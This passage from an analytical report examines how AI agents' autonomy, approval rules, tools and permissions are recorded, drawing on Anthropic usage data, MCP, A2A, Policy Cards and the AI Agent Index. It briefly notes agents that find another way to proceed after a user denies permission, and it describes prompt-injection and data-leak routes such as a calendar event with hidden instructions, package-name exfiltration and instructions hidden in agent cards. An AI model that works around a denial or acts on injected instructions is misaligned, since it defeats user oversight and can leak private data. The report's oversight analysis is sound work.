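These findings all come from one developer's analysis of its own traffic. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and agents that make many calls per task are overrepresented. Anthropic could not tell tests from real use, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. For privacy reasons, it could not inspect the underlying data by hand, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people,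 up to April 2026, but it also covers only one developer and product. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed practitioners, found closer supervision, with 68% of the agents running for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures, with users granting 97% of approval requests. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they look closely.

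Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Real users could refuse more often, because they are working on their own projects and have more to lose. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

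Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because people may also not understand the permission requests that software shows them, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports and uninformative requests in 31. A request typically shows a command without its effects. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains, so even someone who reads the request carefully may not know what the agent will do.

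*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had intended.

A hypothetical agent makes 200 tool calls a day. Its permissions require approval for 20 of them, and its user approves 18 of those without reading them. A person has therefore examined 2 calls, or 1% of the day's total. The agent's documentation would correctly state that 20 calls needed approval, and a simple log would contain 20 human decisions.

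The effect on safety depends on which 2 calls the user read. If they were the day's only payments, the user may have checked everything that mattered. If they were file renames and the payments were among the other 18, the approval rule gave the payments no real protection. A log of how long each request stayed on the screen would help somewhat in identifying unread requests, since a user who approves a forty-line script after one second can't have read it.

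Many users turn off permission requests for some or all actions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, so in practice they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Anthropic responded by changing the default. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* had described a default that asked users to approve every file write and shell command. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three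 blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The session data is weaker evidence because users could choose their mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product change. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a person's approval is safer than an automated check.

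The L1 to L5 scale has no obvious place for auto mode. The user mostly observes, as at L5, but a classifier can still block the agent's actions. A record that lists "risky actions require approval" therefore needs to specify whether a person or a classifier approves them.

### What organisations told the OECD

Organisations that deploy agents report using them more cautiously. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations. None of the 25 reported deploying agentic AI with unrestricted autonomy, according to *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, an OECD post about the results. Many let agents work alone up to a set point, where a person has to review or approve the work before it continues. The organisations mostly use agents for structured tasks with checkable results and limited or reversible errors.

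A Korean-language summary of the paper, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), adds that organisations commonly require a person's approval for irreversible actions such as payments and data deletion. In customer support, for example, an agent searches internal documents and drafts a reply, which an employee corrects and sends. The researchers contacted 74 organisations. The 25 that agreed to take part, nine of them Japanese, were already developing, deploying or otherwise working on agentic AI. Some were more willing to disclose details than others, and according to the paper, the findings reflect organisations' perspectives and not measured effects.

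The interviews are useful evidence of where organisations want a person to step in, but weaker evidence of what happens at those points. A manager can accurately report that payments need approval without knowing that staff approve them without reading them. Anthropic was one of the organisations interviewed, and its usage data show how far practice can differ from a cautious default. The researchers would have needed logs as well as interviews to find such a gap elsewhere. "No unrestricted autonomy" is also an easy standard to meet, since an L5 agent with a spending limit would satisfy it.

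### Autonomy as the hardest task an agent can finish

Another approach is to measure the agent without its users. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can reliably complete without help. They start with records of what agents did on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A program groups low-level actions, such as clicks, into meaningful steps, and those steps into larger tasks. For example, changing a colour theme and adjusting the title fonts might together make up the task of editing a layout. A task's complexity, *k*, is the number of smallest steps it contains.

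Wang and colleagues then calculate the agent's success rate at each level of complexity, SR(*k*), and choose a minimum acceptable rate, *H*. The agent's autonomy is the highest *k* for which SR(*k*) is at least *H*. Suppose an agent completes 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks, 70% of three-step tasks and 40% of four-step tasks. The same agent has an autonomy of 2 if *H* is 80% and 3 if *H* is 60%.

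The measure is meant to help people decide how much to delegate. In one example, a user wants an agent to implement a learning algorithm with an 80% chance of success. The agent has succeeded less often than that on tasks of similar complexity, so under this method the user should split the job into simpler parts. The complexity scale is only approximate, though. When a language model compared sampled pairs of tasks from adjacent levels, it judged the task from the higher level to be more complex in 82.6% of cases.

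This number does not depend on the user's role, so it is closer to Zheng and colleagues' capability grade than to Feng and colleagues' levels. If a record listed "autonomy: 6" on this measure, a reader would learn how much the agent could probably finish alone, but not whether anyone was supervising it.

### What a record of use would add

A record would need several more entries to describe autonomy in use. It would give the default approval setting, with the date and the customers it applies to, and the share of users who change that setting. It would list approval rates separately for different kinds of request, since a combined rate can hide payments that users approve without reading among harmless file edits. It would also give the share of tasks that start without a person present. A fictional entry for the office assistant might read: "Sending waits for the user by default; 30% of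 customers have turned this off; users approve 98% of requests to send; incoming mail starts one task in five."

Developers may have reasons not to publish such figures. Usage data can reveal how a particular customer works, especially if a product has only a few large customers. Anthropic leaves out groups of actions that involve too few customers. This protects those customers but also hides rare uses, some of which may be the riskiest. Some developers may not have the data, because they cannot link separate requests or see what their customers' software does with the results.

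Developers likely have commercial reasons to withhold these figures too. Approval rates near 100% would undermine a claim that people review an agent's actions, and could be used against the developer in a lawsuit after an accident. Competitors could also learn which features customers use and which safeguards they find annoying. Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual sessions, but Anthropic's studies show that a developer can publish aggregate figures without exposing those sessions. Anthropic released its 97% approval rate while explaining why it was replacing manual approval as the default. If developers published the same few figures on a fixed schedule, readers would see them even when the figures did not support a product decision.

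## Recording the tools and permissions an agent has

Usage figures show how closely people watch an agent, but not what it can get hold of while nobody is watching. The office assistant's record listed its tools, data, network access and credentials in separate rows. A full entry on access would connect them tool by tool, as here for three of the tools:

| Tool | Reads or writes | Data and accounts | Network | Credentials | Approval |
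|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Reads | The user's whole mailbox | Mail service only | The user's token | None |
| Open and edit documents | Both | Every document that colleagues have shared with the user | Document service only | The user's token | None for edits; deletion is off |
| Run scripts | Both, inside an isolated container | Whatever files the assistant copies in | One package repository | None | None |

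The credentials column matters because an agent's access depends on its credentials as well as its tools. If the assistant had its own account instead of the user's token, an administrator could restrict the editing tool to one folder. Two customers' agents can therefore have identical tool lists but very different access.

The term "reads" also needs care. A tool that only fetches web pages still sends a request containing each page's address, and an address can contain data. Such a tool can send a password to whoever runs the site without changing anything. The entry therefore has to state where a tool's requests go as well as whether the tool makes changes.

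### Tools whose effects nobody can list

A tool that only reads one calendar is closed, which means a record can list everything it does. A terminal or a browser is open-ended, because its effects depend on what the model types into it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Permission to connect to any MCP server is also open-ended, because each new server can add tools that the record's author didn't know about.

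*Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, gives examples of closed and open-ended tools. A weather tool takes a location and returns the conditions there. Another, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a free-text database query. The query might read one row or delete a table, depending on the database account's rights, but the tool's listing is the same either way. Graphical interfaces are similarly broad. As Reid and colleagues explain, the software around a model can let it see and operate a computer's screen, which potentially makes every program on that computer one of its tools.

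When an agent has an open-ended tool, a list of its tools isn't enough to show the limits of what it can do. The record also has to state which files, network destinations and credentials the tool can use. The assistant's script tool is fairly safe only because its container has no token and can reach only one network destination, a package repository. Data could still leak there, because a script could request a package with a made-up name that contains data, and the repository's operator would see the name.

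### Direct access and reach

An agent's direct access is what it can read or change with the actions available to it at the start. Its reach also includes what it can read or change using the results of earlier actions. For example, MCP's specification describes a shopping tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier. A second tool adds items but needs that identifier, so the agent cannot use it until the first has run.

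The definition can be made exact. Suppose that every action in the agent's action space needs certain inputs, such as a file or a password, and produces certain results. Let *K*₀ be what the agent has at the start, and let *A*₀ be the actions whose inputs are all in *K*₀. Then:

1. Add the results of every action in *A*₀ to *K*₀. This gives *K*₁.
2. Let *A*₁ be every action in the action space whose inputs are all in *K*₁.
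3. Repeat until a round adds no new actions.

In general, *K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ ∪ results(*A*ₙ), and *A*ₙ₊₁ contains every allowed action whose inputs are in *K*ₙ₊₁. Direct access is what the actions in *A*₀ can read or change, and reach is what the actions in the final set can read or change. If the action space is finite, the process must stop, because every round except the last adds at least one action.

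Suppose someone in the personnel department has shared a locked payroll file with the assistant's user and emailed the password separately. The assistant has the three tools in the table above.

| Round | What the assistant has | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user's request | Reading any message; opening any shared document, though the payroll file is still locked |
| 1 | The locked file and the password | Unlocking the file with a script; copying private mail into a shared document |
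| 2 | Everyone's salaries | Writing the salaries into the planning sheet, where colleagues can read them |
| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing new |

No single tool could give the agent access to the salaries. The mail tool can supply the password but can't open the file, the document tool can supply the file but can't unlock it, and the script tool can unlock the file only once it has both. The approval rules don't stop the agent from combining the tools, because reading, editing and running scripts don't require the user's approval. A record of what each tool can access directly would be accurate but would leave out the salaries.

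Reach is an upper bound because it counts everything the agent could do, however unlikely, as if no action ruled out a later one. A developer also can't know what is in a customer's mailbox, so a cautious developer has to assume that some message contains a password. When some actions need approval, it is best to calculate reach twice, with and without them. If the assistant could also send mail, and its user approved the request, it could send the salaries to anyone with an email address.

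The calculation is less precise when an agent has open-ended tools, since nobody can list every action a terminal allows. The developer can instead assume that the terminal can do anything its files, network connections and credentials permit. This will often overstate what the agent can do, but that is a safer error than counting the terminal as one action.

### MCP tool listings

Some of the information in a full entry already exists in machine-readable form. Under MCP, the developer of a service such as a calendar writes a server program that provides tools, and the agent's harness retrieves a list of them from the server. Each tool on the list has a name, a description and a formal template for its inputs. The developer can add a display title, icons, a template for the output, and annotations about the tool's behaviour.

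A March post on the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four behaviour annotations, all of which are yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | What it indicates | Default | What the harness might do if the hint is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | No | Skip the approval request |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something | Yes | Show a warning first |
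| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are worst-case values, so a missing annotation should result in tighter restrictions from the harness. In practice, many servers have no annotations, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

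The specification requires a harness to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how anyone could use a flag they couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each harness decide how much weight to give it. The post recommends network controls or an isolated environment to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

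The post treats display titles as harmless, even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen. This seems too relaxed, since a user asked to approve "View invoice" might approve a tool that pays the invoice. By contrast, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, includes the title among the properties that may not describe a tool faithfully.

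Honest annotations are also limited because each describes only one tool. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's. Researchers demonstrated such an attack on an agent connected to a calendar server by hiding instructions in an event's description, which the agent could act on with a separate tool for running code. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the calendar server's developer could not have known that the agent would also have the code tool.

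Several proposals would add annotations for this kind of risk. One would flag each tool that reads private data, is exposed to untrusted content or can send data out, and would never allow all three in one session after untrusted content has entered it. This would roughly calculate reach using three categories instead of individual actions. It would catch the calendar attack but could miss the payroll example if nobody classified editing a shared sheet as sending data out. A Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations counts six separate proposals in its charter and says they lack a coherent overall perspective.

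A listing also has no standard field for the user's data, the credentials behind a tool or the approval rules. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design to application developers. A server may show different tools to callers with different rights, and may change its list at any time. The sample list in the specification can be cached for five minutes. A published copy would therefore describe one caller's tools at one moment, and would omit any terminal built into the harness.

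### Agent2Agent agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing work from one agent to another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Under A2A, an agent's provider publishes a file called an "agent card" at a fixed location on the provider's website so that other agents can find the agent and connect to it. This file differs from the agent card that practitioners requested in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*.

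The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to have eight fields: name, description, version, connection addresses, "capabilities", input formats, output formats and skills. Six more are optional: the provider, a link to documentation, an icon, the available login methods, the login requirements and digital signatures.

None of these fields lists the agent's tools, and some of the field names could mislead a reader looking for them. "Capabilities" are features of the protocol, such as whether the agent can stream its results. The login fields describe how a caller proves its identity to the agent, not which credentials the agent uses elsewhere. A skill consists of an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, often with example requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept". The office assistant's card might list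 "event planning" with the example "Who is coming on Friday?" without mentioning that the assistant can search the user's whole mailbox.

The omission is deliberate. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol assumes the caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work. Storyteq's *Agent contract specification*, which documents a product that routes requests to agents, states that the card does not describe an agent's tools or permissions. That product controls tool access through a separate key.

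A provider can sign its card, and the specification recommends that callers verify at least one signature before trusting the card. The caller converts the card to the same standard form the provider used, then checks the signature against the provider's public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but not that the card's description is true. Ghumare adds that the caller still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that owns the key. A card's text can also enter the calling model's input, so an attacker could hide instructions in a card.

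### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* proposes a card format for an agent's deployment rules. Each card has ten sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, links to regulatory frameworks, and references. Compliance and governance specialists define the rules, and engineers make the system conform to them.

The controls are closest to an access record. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or escalate). In the paper's example, a bank's payments agent can pay up to 2,000 to an existing payee if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70 and several other conditions hold. A higher risk score requires escalation, as does a first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee. A failed identity check or a sanctions match blocks the payment.

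The three payment rules printed in the paper are much more precise than "payments need approval", which makes gaps visible. A low-risk first payment of 500 to a new payee matches none of them. It is too small to require escalation, but the rule that allows payments excludes new payees. A low-risk payment of 5,000 to an existing payee also matches none of them. The paper calls these rules a selection, so another rule may cover both cases. If not, the outcome depends on what the software does when no rule applies, and a public record would need to include that default.

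A program called a validator checks that a card is complete and consistent. For example, it rejects a card that expires before it takes effect. The checks described in the paper do not look for payments that match no rule, and a card can be valid even if the bank's software does not enforce it. The paper describes enforcement by a gateway between the agent and the payment system, which would make each rule a permission. It also describes agents that read the card and apply the rules themselves, in which case the rules are only instructions.

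Comparing the three formats with a full entry on access shows what each would contribute:

| Part of a full entry | MCP tool listing | A2A agent card | Policy Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool | Yes, for one server | No, only skills | No, only actions that the rules mention |
| Reads or writes | Optional hint | No | Only as far as the named actions show |
| Data and accounts | Only in free text | No | Each rule names a resource |
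| Network limits | One broad hint about outside contact | No | Only if someone writes a rule for them |
| Credentials | No | No | No dedicated field |
| Approval | No | No | Yes, as escalation |

A developer could combine a tool listing with a Policy Card to fill in much of the entry. The credentials would still be missing, and without them nobody could calculate the agent's reach.

### The case against publishing access lists

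A developer that had filled in every field might have good reasons, including security, to keep the result private. An attacker could learn from the office assistant's entry that the assistant reads mail from strangers and can edit shared documents without approval, which is enough to plan an email with hidden instructions. The bank's rules would be even more useful to a criminal, who could keep each payment below the limits that trigger a review. The A2A specification advises providers to leave internal implementation details out of public cards, and to keep sensitive details, such as the addresses of internal services, out of the extended cards that an agent can show to callers who have logged in.

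Public records could also expose trade secrets. A company may have spent years working out which tools to use in a product and how to combine them. A customer's own record could reveal which suppliers and databases the customer uses, so the vendor may not be free to publish it.

The security argument for withholding information is strong for exact limits and the details of one customer's set-up. It is weaker for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy it and look at its tools. An attacker can also guess some of the product's access from its purpose, for example that a mail assistant can read mail.

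The usual reply is that developers can publish categories of access without revealing secrets. For the office assistant, the entry might be: "Reads the user's mail and shared documents. Edits shared documents without approval. Runs code, with no internet access beyond one package repository. Uses the user's credentials. Sends mail only with approval." This entry has no server names, addresses or thresholds, and most of it would be obvious to anyone who had used the product for a day. Entries about missing access are safer still, because an attacker gains little from learning that an agent has no internet connection. That information is also very useful to a customer worried about leaks.

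Categories are too coarse for an outsider to work out a chain like the one that ended with the salaries. The developer could work out such chains privately and publish the results, such as "can copy anything in the user's mailbox into a document that colleagues can read". Readers would have to trust that the developer had done this correctly.

Developers can also give different readers different amounts of detail. The A2A Protocol's guidance on discovery describes registries that return different cards depending on who asks, and a draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes role-based disclosure for the same cards. The public could see the categories while a customer's security team saw the full list. *Policy Cards* suggests two more methods for the future. A company could encrypt its card and give regulators keys that let them confirm compliance without seeing the rules.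 Or the agent could produce a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that no payment in a log broke the bank's rules, but not that the log was complete.

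## Agent indexes compiled by outside researchers

The developer of an agent, or the organisation that runs it, produces its tool listings, agent cards and Policy Cards and decides how much to put in them. In an agent index, outside researchers choose the questions, search public documents for answers and mark where they found nothing. This lets buyers compare products that developers describe in different terms. The main weakness is that the researchers must rely mostly on what developers publish.

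### The 2024 edition

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first such index. It covered 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, with 33 fields for each. Academic groups produced 18 of the systems, and 50 of the 67 specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. The fields included what a system could observe and which actions it could take, but no field covered autonomy level or approval rules.

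Developers were much more open about how their systems worked than about safety. Documentation was available for 47 systems and code for 33, but only 13 had a public safety policy, 5 had published results of internal safety tests and 6 had results from external ones. Casper and colleagues chose not to use the table to score developers, partly because a developer could game a score with perfunctory or selective disclosure.

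The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Agent Index are hard to compare because Staufer and colleagues changed so much. They kept only nine fields unaltered and dropped eight, according to the index's *Further Details* page. The share of agents with disclosed internal safety results rose from 5 of 67 to 5 of 30, but this may not be progress, because the new edition is weighted towards large companies, and a few large companies already accounted for most of the systems with formal safety tests in 2024. Labels also changed, so "None" could mean in 2024 that the researchers had found no information, while in 2025 it means that they had confirmed an absence.

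### How the 2025 edition was compiled

Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates and found 95. They compared the list with other catalogues of agents and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. To get into the Index, an agent had to meet three sets of criteria:

- **Agency (all required).** Besides the autonomy threshold, the agent must pursue complex goals, act on its environment and handle varied tasks. In practice, this meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, had write access to a computer and could choose among tools.
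- **Impact (any one).** The agent had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups, such as the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **Practicality (all required).** The agent is publicly available, works with little configuration and can do general-purpose tasks.

Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms where customers build agents for their own workflows. The general-purpose rule excluded GitHub Copilot, which only does coding. Claude Code qualified because it can do many other tasks by writing code.

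Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields per agent, or 1,350 in total. Each handled the same fields for every agent, which should make the entries in any one field consistent. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. That is under 3% of the fields, though two people agree more easily when one reviews the other's entry than when both fill in the field separately. The team also had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible errors, and checked its suggestions by hand.

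The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and only 4 of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues attribute the higher response rate in 2024, 36%, to the academic groups in that edition. For most agents in the Index, the company has therefore not publicly confirmed or disputed the entry.

The annotators recorded public information. Where possible, they also opened accounts and tried the demos, but they did not run experiments on how agents behaved. Readers can check the entries against archived copies of the sources, but if a developer's documentation is wrong about an approval rule, the Index will probably contain the same mistake.

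For platforms on which customers build agents, the annotators assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. The assessments therefore show how much a product could do, but a particular customer's agent may do less, for instance if half its connectors are switched off.

Fields without ordinary content have one of three labels. "None found" means the annotators found no public information, "None" means a confirmed absence, and "Not applicable" means the field is irrelevant to the agent. The label affects what a reader can conclude from a gap in a record.

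### The entry for Claude Code

The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry is one of the fullest. Its main fields on access and autonomy contain roughly the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation space | File system, bash commands, MCP |
| Action space | File system, bash commands, MCP |
| Autonomy level | L1 to L4, depending on the mode |
| Approval | Required for running bash commands, editing files, and reading files outside the starting directory |
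| Stopping | The user can pause or stop the agent at any time |
| Traces | Summarised reasoning, with a list of the tasks under way |
| Isolation | An optional sandbox restricts bash commands' access to files and the network; the agent can write only to its starting folder and subfolders |

The action space field is accurate but describes almost no limits on what the agent can do, because two of its three items, bash (shell) commands and MCP, are open-ended. The limits are in the isolation and approval fields. The Index has no field for credentials, so the entry doesn't cover whether the agent runs with all of its user's rights or can read passwords stored on the machine. Network access comes up only in connection with the sandbox, which the user has to switch on.

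A range of L1 to L4 covers four of the five levels, so it means little without the note beside it. According to the note, the agent resembles a simple chatbot in plan mode, but with automatic approval on it can take several steps with different tools without asking for approval. Since the user no longer approves actions in that mode, the L4 grade presumably reflects that the agent still asks for clarification.

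The approval field is the most informative of the seven because it lists the actions that need permission. But it omits the fact that users can turn the permission requests off, which appears only in the autonomy field. The isolation field is also incomplete, because it leaves unclear whether the limit on writing also applies to bash commands outside the sandbox. If the limit doesn't apply, one approved command could change any file that the user's account can change.

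The approval field is also out of date, because Anthropic has since added auto mode, which is now the usual default. A reader relying on the entry would wrongly expect a person to approve each command in a typical new session.

Claude Code is the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields. Four of those entries, however, refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the underlying model, and another lists a known incident, a cyber espionage campaign. A complete row therefore reflects how much information is available about an agent, not how safe it is.

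### Autonomy and approval by product type

Staufer and colleagues report clear differences between the three types of product:

| Type | Reported autonomy | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (12 agents) | L1 to L3 for assistants that take turns with the user | Varies; some edit files and run terminal commands |
| Browser (5 agents) | L4 to L5 | Clicking, typing and navigating |
| Enterprise (13 agents) | L1 to L2 while a customer builds the agent, often L3 to L5 once it runs | Updating customer records through connectors (8 of 13) |

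These ranges have many exceptions. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, is at L2 to L4. In the chat category, Perplexity's ordinary chat is at L2 but its Deep Research mode is at L5. A buyer has to look up the specific product, and often the mode, to find the level.

In the enterprise products, an employee builds the agent on a visual canvas, choosing what triggers it, what it may do and which guardrails apply. An event such as a new email then starts the agent, and in six of the products it can complete the task without human involvement. The employee has in effect approved the whole workflow before seeing any of the emails it will process.

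Deployed agents also differ in autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry rates Glean's builder at L1 to L2 but the resulting agent at L5, because the annotator saw no building block for requesting a user's approval. The index's *Zapier Agents* entry says that Zapier's agents run in the background at L3 to L4 and contact the user when a task is ambiguous or something goes wrong. Both products are in the enterprise category, but a company that needs a person to resolve unclear cases would get that by default from Zapier's agents and might have to add it around Glean's.

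Approval rules depend on the risk of the action. Three command-line agents require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents require it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Five agents offer a "watch mode", which lets the user oversee critical actions as they happen.

### Stopping, traces, isolation and MCP

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The remaining six are in neither group. On some enterprise platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Three of the four products without a documented stop option are enterprise products, whose agents may start when nobody is present, so a stop button would not help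 much unless someone also received an alert.

Ten agents show detailed traces of their actions together with their reasoning. Another six show a summary of the reasoning without details of the tool calls, which would be of limited use to an investigator who needs to know which file the agent changed. For many enterprise agents, public information does not make clear whether a customer can follow individual runs. Twelve of the 30 agents offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

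The Index's findings on isolation bear most directly on access, since isolation can limit even open-ended tools. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for 9 of the 30 agents, mainly developer tools and browser agents. For 7 of the 13 enterprise platforms, they found documentation of guardrails that customers can set up but not of containment. The agents without documented isolation may well run in containers that their developers haven't described, but a customer could not use the Index to argue that one of them was unable to access something.

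Twenty agents support MCP, including 12 of the 13 enterprise agents, according to the AI Agent Index home page. Since customers can connect new servers, the action space field for these agents is best read as a minimum of what they can do. A more precise record would list the servers connected by default and show who can add others.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and HubSpot Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examine one product of each type more closely. ChatGPT Agent is OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks on websites, Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and HubSpot Breeze lets businesses build agents that work with their customer records. This comparison combines the case studies with details from the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* and the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entries:

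| | ChatGPT Agent | Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during design, L5 when events trigger it |
| Where it acts | A virtual browser and a terminal | The user's browser | Internal databases, customer records and other company tools |
| Approval | Some steps, such as checking out a shopping cart | "Not applicable" | On by default, but triggered agents can run without it |
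| Isolation | A virtual computer hosted remotely; the terminal has limited network access | "None found" | Tool permissions and user roles |
| Stopping | At any time | At any time | No documented option |
| Outside testing | SecureBio tested biological risks | "None found" | A penetration test, with no published method or results |

The ChatGPT Agent entry clearly explains why it lists a range of levels. The user can take over the work and hand it back (L2), the agent can ask for feedback (L3), and in some cases it continues if the user doesn't reply (L4). The agent works on a hosted computer, so it has no direct access to files on the user's own machine. The phrase "limited network access" is easy to misread because it applies only to the terminal. The agent also has a browser, so it may still be able to send data to an outside website.

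Comet's level depends on one annotator's experience. The annotator could not decide between L4 and L5 because the agent had not asked for approval in any task they tried. This is weak evidence, as those tasks may not have included a payment or a login. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reports that Perplexity had added controls requiring explicit permission for such steps. That update came by November 2025, before the Index's cut-off date, but the approval field is still marked "Not applicable".

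The entry and the paper also differ on what Comet's user can do during a task. According to the entry, the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. The paper describes Comet as having "no means for user involvement during execution", which rules out stopping the agent as well as steering it.

The most serious problem in the Comet entry is that the action space field understates the agent's access. The field reads "Actions in the browser", but the known incidents field, at the end of the entry, mentions a hidden MCP interface that could run commands on the computer's operating system. A reader who consulted only the access fields would have wrongly concluded that Comet could not run programs on the user's computer. The action space field was based on Perplexity's own description of the product, whereas outside scrutiny had revealed the interface.

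HubSpot Breeze has the narrowest tools of the three. Staufer and colleagues write that its focus on internal systems creates "a natural sandbox that limits external impact". That is fair insofar as the agent can't browse the web freely. But customer records are among a company's most sensitive data, and an agent that wrongly changed thousands of them would do serious damage without acting outside the company's systems. The harm Breeze can do there depends on which records its account can change.

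### Missing safety information

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. The gaps are concentrated in the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) have no information. If missing information was counted the same way in both totals, about 8% of the entries outside those fields are missing. The share of safety entries missing is 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Enterprise developers tend to document compliance and data security instead of tests of the agent, and developers of platforms on which customers build agents often leave the guardrails to the customer.

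Some of these gaps do not show that a developer withheld anything. The paper's chart of the whole Index uses one colour for "None" and "None found", so it combines confirmed absences with failed searches. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and a blank there may mean that nobody has reported one. Staufer and colleagues list incidents or security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents, so up to 22 of the 135 gaps could come from this field. Without it, there would still be 113 gaps in 210 entries, or 54%, so the main finding holds.

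The paper gives inconsistent counts of system cards that cover an agent specifically. Its findings count four, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but its case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The difference may depend on how strictly such a card is defined. Claude Code's entry refers to a section on agentic misuse in a model's card, which a strict definition would exclude. The Index's home page does not list Gemini 2.5 Computer Use under that name among its 30 agents.

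The totals for outside testing have a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues report that 23 agents have no information about it, which leaves seven, but they name only three agents with documented tests. ChatGPT Agent is not among the three, although its own entry describes SecureBio's work. Testing still looks sparse overall. Of the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index classes as having frontier levels of autonomy, at most four disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. For assessing a particular product, its entry and the linked sources are more reliable than the totals.

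### Corrections and coverage

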